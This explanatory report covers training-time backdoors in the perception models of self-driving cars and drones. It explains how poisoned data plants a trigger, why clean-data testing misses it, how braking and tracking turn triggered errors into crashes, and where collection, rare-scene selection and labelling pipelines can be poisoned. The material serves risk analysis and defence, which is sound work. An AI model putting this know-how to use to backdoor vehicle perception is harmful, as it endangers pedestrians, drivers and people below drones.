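# Backdoor risks in the perception models of self-driving cars and drones

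## How cars and drones perceive, and what a training-time backdoor is

A self-driving car or autonomous drone steers using software that works out what is around it from sensor readings, many times a second. Neural networks now do much of this work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using many examples, rather than on rules written by hand. A training-time backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a network acquires when someone tampers with those examples or with the training itself. The network works normally until its input contains the trigger, which is a pattern, object or condition that the attacker chose. It then makes the error the attacker wanted.

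How much such an error matters depends on where the tampered network sits between the sensors and the wheels or rotors.

### From sensor to motion

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, describes a chain of perception, planning and control in which each stage relies on the output of the one before. A wrong detection can therefore lead to a wrong plan and then a wrong movement. Perception uses several kinds of sensor. Cameras are cheap and supply the fine detail needed to recognise signs. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Radar measures range and speed and works in fog and rain, but its resolution is coarser.

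An object detector takes these readings, draws a box around each object and gives the box a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors into one estimate. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before detection, while late fusion matches up boxes from separate detectors.

Vehicles differ in which of the later stages are learned. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is unusually easy to inspect, and its *Perception component reference implementation design* and *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describe its defaults.

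| Stage | What it does | Default in Autoware 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the position, shape and class of objects | Neural network on LiDAR points, alongside a clustering method that needs no training |
| Tracking and late fusion | Matches detections across frames and detectors, gives each object an identity, estimates its velocity | Conventional algorithm |
| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go | Conventional algorithm that follows the lanes of a map; a learned model is optional |
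| Planning | Chooses the vehicle's own trajectory | Hand-written rules; a learned planner is optional |
| Control | Turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking | Conventional controller |

In this design, the car can still avoid an obstacle that a detector misses. The tracker keeps an object when one detector loses it. A separate step removes ground points from the LiDAR cloud and sends the rest to the planner as obstacles, whether or not the neural network recognised them.

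Commercial systems can rely far more heavily on learned components. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Both feed a learned decoder that predicts other road users' behavior and generates the car's trajectory, which a separate onboard layer checks. Waymo (2026) still described the same fast-and-slow split in August 2026. Autoware's developers plan to go further, towards a single network that maps sensor data to a trajectory with no explicit boxes or lanes in between. They note that such networks are hard to debug and validate. Such networks also have fewer intermediate outputs to check for signs of a backdoor.

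### What differs on a drone

Weight and power largely determine what a drone can carry. The smallest drones in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) weigh about 30 grams and have roughly 100 to 200 milliwatts for all their electronics, which generally rules out LiDAR and stereo cameras. Most rely on a single camera. If a backdoor corrupts how the software interprets that camera's images, the drone may have no second sensor to check the result against.

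Larger drones can carry more computing hardware. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (Rasul, Tasnim et al., 2025) describes a 4.6-kilogram aircraft with downward-facing cameras and a small onboard computer. The computer runs both the software that estimates the aircraft's position and a neural network that detects the helipad in about 33 milliseconds per image. That timing comes from a test on 120 stored images, and the first flights carried neither the cameras nor the computer.

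A drone does not have to rely on a learned model to land. The open-source drone autopilot PX4 has an experimental landing module, off by default, described in *Vision Target Estimator (VTE)*. It combines camera sightings of a target, such as a printed marker, with satellite positioning, and rejects readings that are too far from its own prediction. Once it has worked out the offset between the two sources, the drone can land even if the camera no longer detects the marker. The other typical drone task is following a target. Skydio, a US manufacturer, sells a drone that keeps a person or vehicle in frame and finds them again after they briefly pass out of view.

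### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

The usual formal definition comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They imagine a customer who receives a trained model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold *a*. Write *H* for the model that honest training would have produced, *B* for the backdoored one, and let *P(x)* = 1 when input *x* contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. The attacker then has two aims:

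- on the customer's clean validation data, the accuracy of *B* is at least *a*;
- whenever *P(x)* = 1, *B(x)* is the output the attacker chose, and it differs from *H(x)*.

Attackers commonly plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. Most of the training set is clean, but a small poisoned part pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over both parts, which works best if the model learns both the ordinary task and the attacker's rule. For a classifier, the attacker's chosen output is a wrong class. For an object detector, *MOBA* (2025), a study of LiDAR backdoors, lists false detections and missed objects as typical results.

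In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also falsifies the labels, so a careful reviewer could spot a stop sign marked as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attacker places the trigger on examples that already belong to the target class, and the model learns to treat it as evidence for that class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, regards clean-label poisoning as more realistic because the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling, but notes that it typically takes more poisoned samples. *MIRAGE* (Parsons, 2026) still reached 73% success against a LiDAR detector with only 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

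Several other attacks can look like a backdoor attack to someone at the roadside. An evasion attack, or adversarial example, alters the input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review of the early literature, point out that the attacker must compute a pattern that exploits the model's existing weaknesses, usually a new one for each input. Some printed patches work on many inputs, and Gao and colleagues liken them to a "ghost" backdoor, but the patch's design still depends on the model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger first, and training makes the model respond to it.

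Sensor spoofing corrupts the data before it reaches the model. For example, an attacker can fire laser pulses at a LiDAR so that the point cloud contains an obstacle that does not exist, and a detector with no backdoor will report it. An ordinary software backdoor is hidden program code, such as a secret login, whereas a neural network's backdoor lies in its weights. A code review will not find a backdoor in the weights, because all the code around it can be clean. Conventional poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across the board, which routine testing tends to reveal.

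One way to tell these apart is to imagine replacing the model with an honestly trained one. A backdoor trigger should then lose nearly all its effect, but a spoofed obstacle would still be there. An adversarial patch might still work, since such patches often transfer between models.

NIST adds that a backdoor attack requires influence over both the model's training and what the finished model sees. Both requirements matter for any risk rating. On a road, something as simple as a sticker can meet the second.

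### The BadNets stop-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on traffic signs in 2017. Their detector was Faster R-CNN, then a leading design, which proposes regions of an image that may contain an object and classifies each one. They trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, grouped into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The attacker in this scenario runs the whole training job for a customer. The poisoned examples were stop signs carrying one of three triggers, each a small picture about the size of a Post-it note. They were relabelled as speed-limit signs, so this was dirty-label poisoning. Gu and colleagues give no poisoning rate for this test.

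| Model | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classed as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 90.0% | 88.3% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The yellow-square model's average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so a customer who looked only at the average would have accepted it. But its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by more than five points, and the bomb model's fell by twelve. A customer with a good reference model might have questioned those drops.

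The sticker does some harm by itself, but nearly all of the effect comes from the training. A second version of the attack, which gave a random wrong label to any kind of sign with the trigger, helps to separate the two. The untampered model correctly classified 90.0% of signs without a yellow square and 82.0% of signs with one. The backdoored model correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square.

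The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is the paper's best-known result, but it has the least evidence behind it because it rests on one photograph of one sign. The 95% is the model's score for that image, not a success rate. The test did not involve a vehicle, and a car that gets right-of-way rules from a detailed map might not depend on reading the sign.

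The experiment and its detector are now dated, but the experiment still shows that a model can pass its acceptance test while carrying the attacker's rule. In a further experiment, part of that rule survived retraining on Swedish signs. More recent work has moved to other sensors. *MOBA* found that a physical trigger aimed at LiDAR also worked against models that fuse LiDAR with cameras.

### Why perception is exposed

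A neural network can learn an extra rule alongside its main task. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues trained a small network to read digits correctly unless a trigger was present, in which case it should report the next digit up. The network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, and failed to follow the attacker's rule on only 0.56% of digits with the trigger. In the traffic-sign models, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in view. Detectors normally learn to respond to particular visual features, and they can learn to respond to a yellow square in the same way.

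Ordinary validation cannot expose the rule, because the validation images do not contain the trigger. Testing on a million clean images would measure the detector's everyday accuracy, but not its response to a sticker that appears in none of them. To find the rule, a team would have to guess the trigger or look for traces of it in the data or the weights.

A bank can restrict who sends inputs to its fraud model, but a car's cameras record whatever is beside the road and a drone's cameras record whatever is below it. An attacker can therefore trigger a backdoor by placing an object in view, without access to the vehicle at the time. According to Gao and colleagues, physical triggers also work more reliably than most adversarial examples when the angle or light changes, because the attacker can choose an object that a camera picks up easily. Passers-by may notice the object without finding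 it suspicious.

### Reading the numbers

Most attack studies report a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that someone has tampered with. The rate depends on what a study counts as an example. Suppose a team trains a sign detector on 10,000 images, and an attacker has altered 50 of them. A study that counts images would report a rate of 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%. If the images contain 40,000 labelled signs and the attacker altered one sign in each of the 50 images, a study that counts signs would report 0.125% for the same attack. Studies also differ on whether they alter existing examples or add new ones. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones, the added images are equal to 10% of the original set but make up 9.1% of the final one.

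The attack success rate is the share of triggered objects on which the model makes the intended error. If a team tests 200 stop signs with the trigger, and the detector labels 180 as speed limit signs, labels 14 correctly and misses 6, the rate is 180 / 200 = 90%. The 6 missed signs don't count as successes, although a car might drive past those too. If a detector without the backdoor also labels 4 of the 200 stop signs as speed limit signs, the backdoor accounts for 88 of the 90 percentage points. Some detector studies also report a true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that still receive their correct class.

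Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for object detectors. For example, a detector might draw five boxes labelled "stop" when there are four real stop signs. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth are right. Precision at each correct box is the share of boxes so far that are right, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The sign the detector missed scores zero, so the average precision for stop signs is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If the detector has two other classes that score 0.75 and 0.90, the mAP is the mean of all three, about 0.78. Benchmarks differ in how much a box must overlap the real object to count as right, and in how they smooth the calculation.

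Attack studies normally report mean average precision (mAP) on clean images as evidence that the backdoor would escape notice. A steady mAP gives the buyer little assurance, because it averages over classes and can hide a drop in one of them. If the average precision for one class falls by 0.06, mAP falls by only 0.02 with three classes and by 0.006 with ten.

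## What a triggered error does to a moving vehicle

An attack success rate measures how often an attack makes a model produce a wrong output. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the rest of the vehicle does with that output, how long the error lasts, and how much room the vehicle has left when it ends. Much of the evidence comes from evasion attacks on untampered models and from a fatal crash that involved no attack. This evidence is still relevant to backdoors because a tracker or brake controller receives the same wrong bounding box whatever caused the error.

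### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

| Error | Likely physical result | What can absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | The car enters a junction without stopping | A map that marks the stop line; detection of crossing traffic; an attentive driver |
| Pedestrian reported as a car | The software predicts the wrong path and brakes late | Emergency braking that reacts to anything in the way |
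| Obstacle vanishes | The car does not brake | Another sensor with its own detector; a track that outlasts the gap |
| Phantom object appears | The car brakes hard and risks a rear-end collision | Another sensor that finds the road clear |
| Lane appears shifted | The car drifts towards oncoming traffic or the verge | A map or satellite position; an attentive driver |
| Real landing pad rejected | The drone stays up while its battery drains | An alternative landing site; a pilot |
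| False landing pad accepted | The drone descends onto people, traffic or water | A check against the expected position; a pilot |

Reporting a pedestrian as a car can lead to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, though it may look like the mildest of these errors because the planner still receives an object to avoid. Prediction software generally assumes that a car in a lane will continue along it, whereas a person may walk straight across.

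A second sensor helps only if its readings can affect what the car does. Khan and colleagues point out that fusion software needs a way to reconcile conflicting readings, and that attackers can target it. Suppose the LiDAR detects an obstacle but the camera does not. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it will stop for the obstacle, but also for every phantom that one sensor produces. Braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle filters out those phantoms, but the car will then drive into anything that one of them misses.

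### How many frames have to be wrong

A camera captures a stop sign many times as the car approaches, and the software has to combine those readings into one decision. Suppose a trigger fools the detector in 80% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. Over ten frames, a car that accepts a stop sign after one correct reading would miss it only if all ten readings were wrong, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With the same detector and trigger, a car that needs at least five correct readings would miss the sign if six or more were wrong, which has a probability of 97%.

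Real frames are not independent, because successive images show the same sticker in the same light from almost the same angle. Glare that washes out the trigger may do so for the whole approach. The trigger may also cover too few pixels to activate the backdoor from far away, yet work every time close up. At the extreme, a backdoor that works in 80% of frames overall could work in all ten frames on 80% of approaches and in none on the rest.

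| Car's rule | Attack works, independent frames | Attack works, all frames alike |
|---|---|---|
| One correct frame registers the stop sign | 11% | 80% |
| Five correct frames register the stop sign | 97% | 80% |
| One false frame registers a phantom sign | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Real approaches probably fall between these two columns, so a tester cannot calculate the rate per approach from the rate per frame and has to measure whole approaches.

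Some commercial cars use something close to the one-frame rule. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from top-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. An attacker has to fool such a car only once to insert a false sign, but has to succeed at every moment when the car could register a real sign to hide it. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

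They also tried three published sign-hiding attacks, all of them evasion attacks, on the cars themselves. Of 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs. Both successes hid stop signs from the same car, which was one of the three with the memory, so the memory cannot fully explain the failures. Another likely reason is that the researchers designed the stickers on public models, and the patterns did not carry over to the models in the cars. A backdoor avoids that problem because the model has already been trained to respond to the trigger, but the memory would still be an obstacle. If a backdoor turns stop signs into speed limits, the car could remember the stop sign from a single correct frame, as well as a false limit from a single wrong one.

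The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. They measured which signs the car displayed to the driver, so they don't show how a car that acts on signs by itself would have moved.

### Room to brake

A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, that is about 32 m with moderate braking of 3 m/s² and 14 m with hard braking of 7 m/s². Each second of delay before the brakes act adds 14 m. At 100 km/h, the braking distances are four times as long.

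A temporary error can do as much harm as a permanent one. Suppose a backdoor hides a pedestrian from a car travelling at 50 km/h until the car is 25 m away. With half a second of delay and hard braking, the car needs 21 m and stops in time. If the tracker first requires ten frames in which the pedestrian is detected, at ten frames per second, the delay grows to at least a second and the car needs at least 28 m, so it can't stop in time. Braking hard when nothing is there can also cause a rear-end collision. A driver following at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, needs a gap of about 21 m.

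Small position errors can cause a collision. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested this in closed-loop simulation, where the car's outputs steer it and so affect what it senses next. The attacker was another car that falsified the data it shared with the victim, so this was neither a backdoor nor an evasion attack on a camera. It shifted the reported position of other vehicles by at most half a metre. Shifting a car from the next lane into the victim's lane made the victim brake on a clear road, and shifting a stopped car out of the lane suppressed braking and caused a collision. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. It had about 0.6 m of road left and would have needed 2.7 m to stop, braking at 7 m/s². The victim had a tracker, but a tracker cannot average out an error that is in the same direction in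 every frame.

A human driver may not have time to correct the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems steer out of their lane within a driver's reaction time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the software's output as the car approached her.

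| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
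| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The car's radar first detected the woman walking across the road at a range of about 107 m, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed her class, it handled her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it treated her as stationary or predicted a path from the new class. Until a second and a half before the crash, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. The software also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

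By the time the software located her fully in the car's path, the car was about 22 m away and traveling at 43 mph (70 km/h). Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 m to stop. Because of a limit on how quickly braking could build up, reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and it accepted that the car would brake later in real emergencies. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when doing so could only soften a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

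Two other safeguards could have helped. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The human operator had a clear line of sight but looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The unstable classification was one of several failures that led to the death.

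Uber later removed the braking pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In the company's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

A backdoor could exploit a tracker that discards an object's history whenever its class changes, without producing a steady wrong class. If a trigger made a pedestrian's label flicker between "car", "bicycle" and "unknown", the tracker would lose the pedestrian's path, even though the attack success rate for any one of those classes might be low.

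### Attacks on complete driving systems

Researchers have also tested deliberate attacks on whole driving systems. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three object-hiding attacks on four detectors, with tracking, planning and control included. It found limitations that kept these attacks from strongly affecting the vehicle, and proposed a new attack that took the whole system into account. The 2026 *Experimental Evaluation* cites work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection had no effect at the vehicle level.

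Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* where such errors can be blocked before they affect the vehicle. They tested three open-source driving programs from a public competition by placing evasion patches in CARLA, a driving simulator. They knew the weights of each program's neural network but could not alter the program. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs.

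Patches designed to steer the car failed. In the two programs where the researchers traced the reason, the patch bent the path that the network predicted, but later stages kept the car on course. One safeguard was a rule that compares the predicted path with the next point on the satellite-navigation route and, if they differ too much, steers for that point. With this rule switched off, the car left its lane in one program but stayed on course in the other, probably because of the conventional controller that turns the path into steering. The rule alone made steering attacks on one program impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town.

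That rule corrects only direction, so it doesn't prevent a network from wrongly stopping the vehicle. It would override a backdoored network as readily as a fooled one. The attackers knew the weights, so a pattern's failure to transfer between networks can't explain why these attacks failed. The evidence is still narrow. The programs date from 2021 and 2022, the tests covered two locations, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches.

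Newer designs may have less conventional software to catch an error. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, note that neural networks now often supplement or replace rule-based controllers, so a perception error can feed directly into steering and braking. The results on such designs are mixed:

- *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical-style patches on networks that generate the car's trajectory. On one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. Over a larger set of drives, one planner's score fell by no more than 3.3%.
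- *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text inputs of driving models that also reason in words. In closed-loop tests, successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on which input the attacker altered. Some attacks hid one failure while causing another.

*ReasonBreak* concludes that the error measured on recorded data cannot fully predict the harm in a closed loop. *AD²* (2026) describes research on attacks against end-to-end driving in closed-loop conditions as very limited.

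### What changes in the air

A car in trouble can usually brake to a halt, although stopping in a live lane can be dangerous. Aircraft have no equivalent, since a multirotor drone can hover only while its battery lasts and it can hold its position, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up. Small drones with a single camera also have little redundancy, and they may be flying over people. If the 4.6-kilogram aircraft that Rasul and colleagues built fell from 30 m, it would hit the ground at about 87 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

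Each time a drone rejects a real landing pad, it uses up battery, and repeated rejections may force it to land wherever it is. It could also accept a false pad and land at a place the attacker chose. PX4's check against satellite positioning could discard a false pad that appears far from the expected position, but a drone that picks an emergency landing site by camera has no expected position to check against.

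*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at NDSS in 2026, tested an evasion attack on commercial person-following drones in flight, using an umbrella with a printed pattern. Such a drone typically keeps its distance by holding the box around the person at a constant size. The umbrella made the tracker shrink the box onto a small part of the pattern. The drone's software treated the smaller box as a sign that the person had moved away, so the drone flew closer.

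Closed-loop behaviour matters here because the drone's movement changes how large an object appears. An object looks twice as tall at half the distance. If the tracker outputs a box at half its proper height, a drone that starts 12 m away has to move to 6 m before the box regains its original size. The drone will keep approaching if the error grows as it gets closer.

Xie and colleagues flew each of three commercial drones ten times:

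| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) | Came within 6 m (camera-spoofing range) | Came within 0.5 m (crash range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 80% |

The researchers captured a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with one of their umbrellas. They did not know which tracking models these products used. Only that umbrella worked on the products, and it fooled all three. The researchers suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state. They also report 100% success against trackers whose design they knew, but in that test an operator moved the drone along the ground by hand.

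A backdoor that shrank the tracker's box would affect the same distance control. Police and border agencies use target-following drones, and Xie and colleagues note that others have misused them to stalk people or carry explosives. Capturing a stalker's drone could be self-defence. If an armed drone's tracker locked onto the wrong object, the drone could aim its weapon at the wrong target, and nobody could call it off if the radio link were lost.

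### One model in many vehicles

A backdoor in a model's weights affects every vehicle that runs the model, because the manufacturer copies the same weights into each one, whereas a cracked lens affects only one vehicle. Suppose an attacker puts one trigger sticker on a stop sign and 1,000 cars pass it. A backdoor that works on 80% of passes would cause an expected 800 misreadings, compared with 0.1 if each car had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of misreading the sign.

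Shared faults also weaken redundancy inside a vehicle. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if two cameras feed copies of the same backdoored model, both copies are likely to miss a pedestrian who carries the trigger. A backup protects against this only if the same trigger doesn't also fool it. It could use another sensor with separately sourced training data, or a method that needs no training, such as Autoware's clustering of LiDAR points.

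Driving many miles without encountering the trigger, like testing on clean images, gives little assurance that a perception model has no backdoor. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

An operator has to respond to a shared fault across its whole fleet. Uber stopped testing on public roads at all its sites the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months. An operator who discovers a backdoor may be able to remove it from every vehicle with one software update. Until that update is ready, any vehicle running the model could respond to the trigger, so the operator may have to take them all out of service.

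## How training data is collected and labelled, and where it can be poisoned

A backdoor that affects a whole fleet can start with a few training frames. Before a perception model learns from a frame, somebody records it, software selects it, and people or other models label it, often at different companies. An attacker's options depend on which of these steps they can reach. An attacker who can change labels can use dirty-label poisoning, while one who can change only the scene is limited to clean-label poisoning unless a later step mislabels the scene.

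| Step | Who could tamper | What they could change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Anyone who can put an object in view | Scenes only | A reviewer who finds the object odd |
| Upload from customer cars | Someone who controls a car's computer | Images and sensor data | Proof of which car sent the data; disagreement between sensors |
| Selection of rare scenes | An insider; outsiders only indirectly | Which scenes enter the dataset | Comparison with a random sample |
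| Labelling by people | A labeller or a vendor's staff | Labels | A second, independent labeller |
| Labelling by a model | Whoever trained or supplied the model | Labels, in bulk | Human audit; an unrelated second model |
| Buying or downloading data | The seller, the host or a contributor | Scenes and labels | A checksum, but only for changes after release |
| Generating synthetic scenes | The generator's supplier | Scenes, and sometimes labels | Comparison with real recordings |
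| Federated learning | Any participating vehicle | Updates to the model | Limits on the size of each update |

### Recording and upload

Some recordings come from specially marked test cars. Volkswagen's *Privacy Policy for the Research, Development, Testing, And Validation*, dated January 2025, covers such cars, which film public roads and private sites in Germany for Volkswagen and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. Volkswagen shares recordings with outside development companies and may send data outside the EU.

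Customers' cars now supply footage too. Mercedes-Benz relied on test vehicles until the end of July 2025, when it began collecting video from its customer fleet, according to *More safety on the roads*, a company release carried by Automotive World. Škoda's *Learning from data* (2026) announced that the Volkswagen Group would extend a similar programme to around 40 European countries from January 2026. BMW started a similar programme in Germany that April (BMW, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla trains its driving software on data crowd-sourced from drivers.

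The three European programmes need the owner's consent and record selected moments rather than whole journeys. Emergency braking, hard manual braking and sudden swerves can trigger an upload. Volkswagen Group cars then send camera images, the speed, the steering angle and the objects their sensors detected. BMW clips last up to 120 seconds, according to BMWBLOG. Other road users cause many of these events, so the carmaker does not fully control what its cars record.

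An owner who gained control of a car's computer could, in principle, upload false recordings. The carmaker can require each car to sign its data cryptographically, but a signature shows only which device sent a recording. If an attacker plants an object for a genuine camera to film, the clip will still be correctly signed.

Privacy rules can make it harder to remove poisoned data later. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number as soon as a clip arrives, so it cannot link the clip to a particular car. If one car turned out to have sent false clips, BMW could not use that number to find the rest of that car's clips. The place and time of recording could help instead. BMW's *Video Data from Customer Vehicles* lists location among the data the company collects, and Mercedes-Benz lets bystanders request deletion by giving the time and place of a recording.

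A planted object does not automatically create a backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants a model to read stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. If the attacker sticks yellow squares on real stop signs along a collection route, honest labellers will still mark them as stop signs, and the model will learn to ignore the square. The attacker would have to put the squares on real speed-limit signs instead. Parsons assumes an attacker who uses this approach with cars as the target class, placing an object on cars that data-collection vehicles will pass, though the experiment itself added simulated points to existing LiDAR scans.

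### Searching for rare scenes

Most driving footage is uneventful, so developers search it for moments their models handle badly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI system called the Critic flags poor driving, and riders and local communities report problems. Waymo then extracts the relevant data, labels it automatically, retrains its models, and tests them in simulation before a safety review.

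Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a more explicit search. The company receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. Its Meteor software finds a failure, proposes a reason for it, and searches the archive for similar scenes. If those scenes confirm the weakness, Meteor automatically picks examples for training. In Mobileye's example, the model gave too little weight to small, low or oddly shaped obstacles.

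Such a search can greatly increase the share of planted examples. Suppose a fleet records 10 million clips, and 100 of them (0.001%) contain a planted object. The software keeps half of those 100 because the object looks unusual, and one in 1,000 of the other clips. The resulting training set has about 10,050 clips, and 50 of them (0.5%) contain the object. A random sample of the same size would probably contain none. In general, the search multiplies the odds that a clip contains the object by the ratio of the two selection rates, here 0.5 / 0.001 = 500.

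Those rates are illustrative, and the effect depends on whether the software flags the object. A small sticker on a parked car may not be flagged if the model already recognises the car. Meteor also ignores one-off events that Mobileye considers too rare to train against. Several similar objects are more likely to look like a systematic weakness. A developer could check for this by comparing the selected clips with a random sample and asking why one unusual object or street appears so often.

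### Labels made by people

Carmakers often buy labels from specialist companies. Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, says one such company, Scale AI, has a workforce of 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Scale AI's customers include Toyota and General Motors. Its labels come from people, an algorithm or both. Some labellers are employees of outsourcing firms, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. Others are independent contractors on online platforms, who are paid for a task only if the client approves the result.

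A customer may not know who or what produced a label. The Information reported that the warehouse-robot maker Dexterity was unimpressed by labels from Scale AI that "seemed almost AI-generated". Dexterity moved to a smaller vendor, as did the self-driving truck company Kodiak Robotics. Neither case involved an attack, but a customer that cannot trace an ordinary labelling error would also struggle to trace a malicious label.

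Dividing labelling among many people limits how much data any one of them can poison. If 1,000 labellers share a million frames equally, each handles 1,000. Someone who falsified all of theirs would poison 0.1% of the dataset, and a second labeller or a spot check would soon reveal it. Reaching 0.5% would take five such people. A vendor's administrator, or someone who breaks into the vendor's labelling software, could alter far more labels and spread the changes thinly across the dataset.

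### Labels made by models

PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, also sells driving data and machine-made labels. *Closing the Ground-Truth Gap in Physical AI*, by its product director (Yuan, 2026), reports that machine labelling produces about ten times the output of manual labelling, and that roughly 98% of the labels pass the company's internal checks the first time. PlusAI also tests the labels against its own driving system. This helps catch ordinary mistakes, but if the labelling model and the driving system learned from the same poisoned data, both could make the same error and the test could miss it.

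The overall error rate can hide this danger. Suppose two labelling methods each mislabel 0.5% of stop signs. One makes its mistakes at random, so they don't give the new model a consistent rule to learn. The other mislabels every stop sign that carries a particular sticker, and no others. A model trained on the second method's labels can learn the sticker as a trigger. An attacker who could change only scenes could then get false labels into the training data without touching the labelling process. Digital Divide Data, a labelling company, warns that mistakes in machine-made labels tend to repeat in patterns that normal quality checks miss. The company sells human review, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

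Developers can also download a labelling model, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter driving model that can write labels explaining why a car should slow down or change lanes. NVIDIA compared these labels with experts' annotations on about 8,000 clips, using another model as the judge. The similarity score was 0.652, against 0.450 for a general-purpose model. Because the score is an average, errors that occur only with a rare trigger would barely change it. If someone had tampered with the labelling model's weights, such errors could spread to every dataset it labelled.

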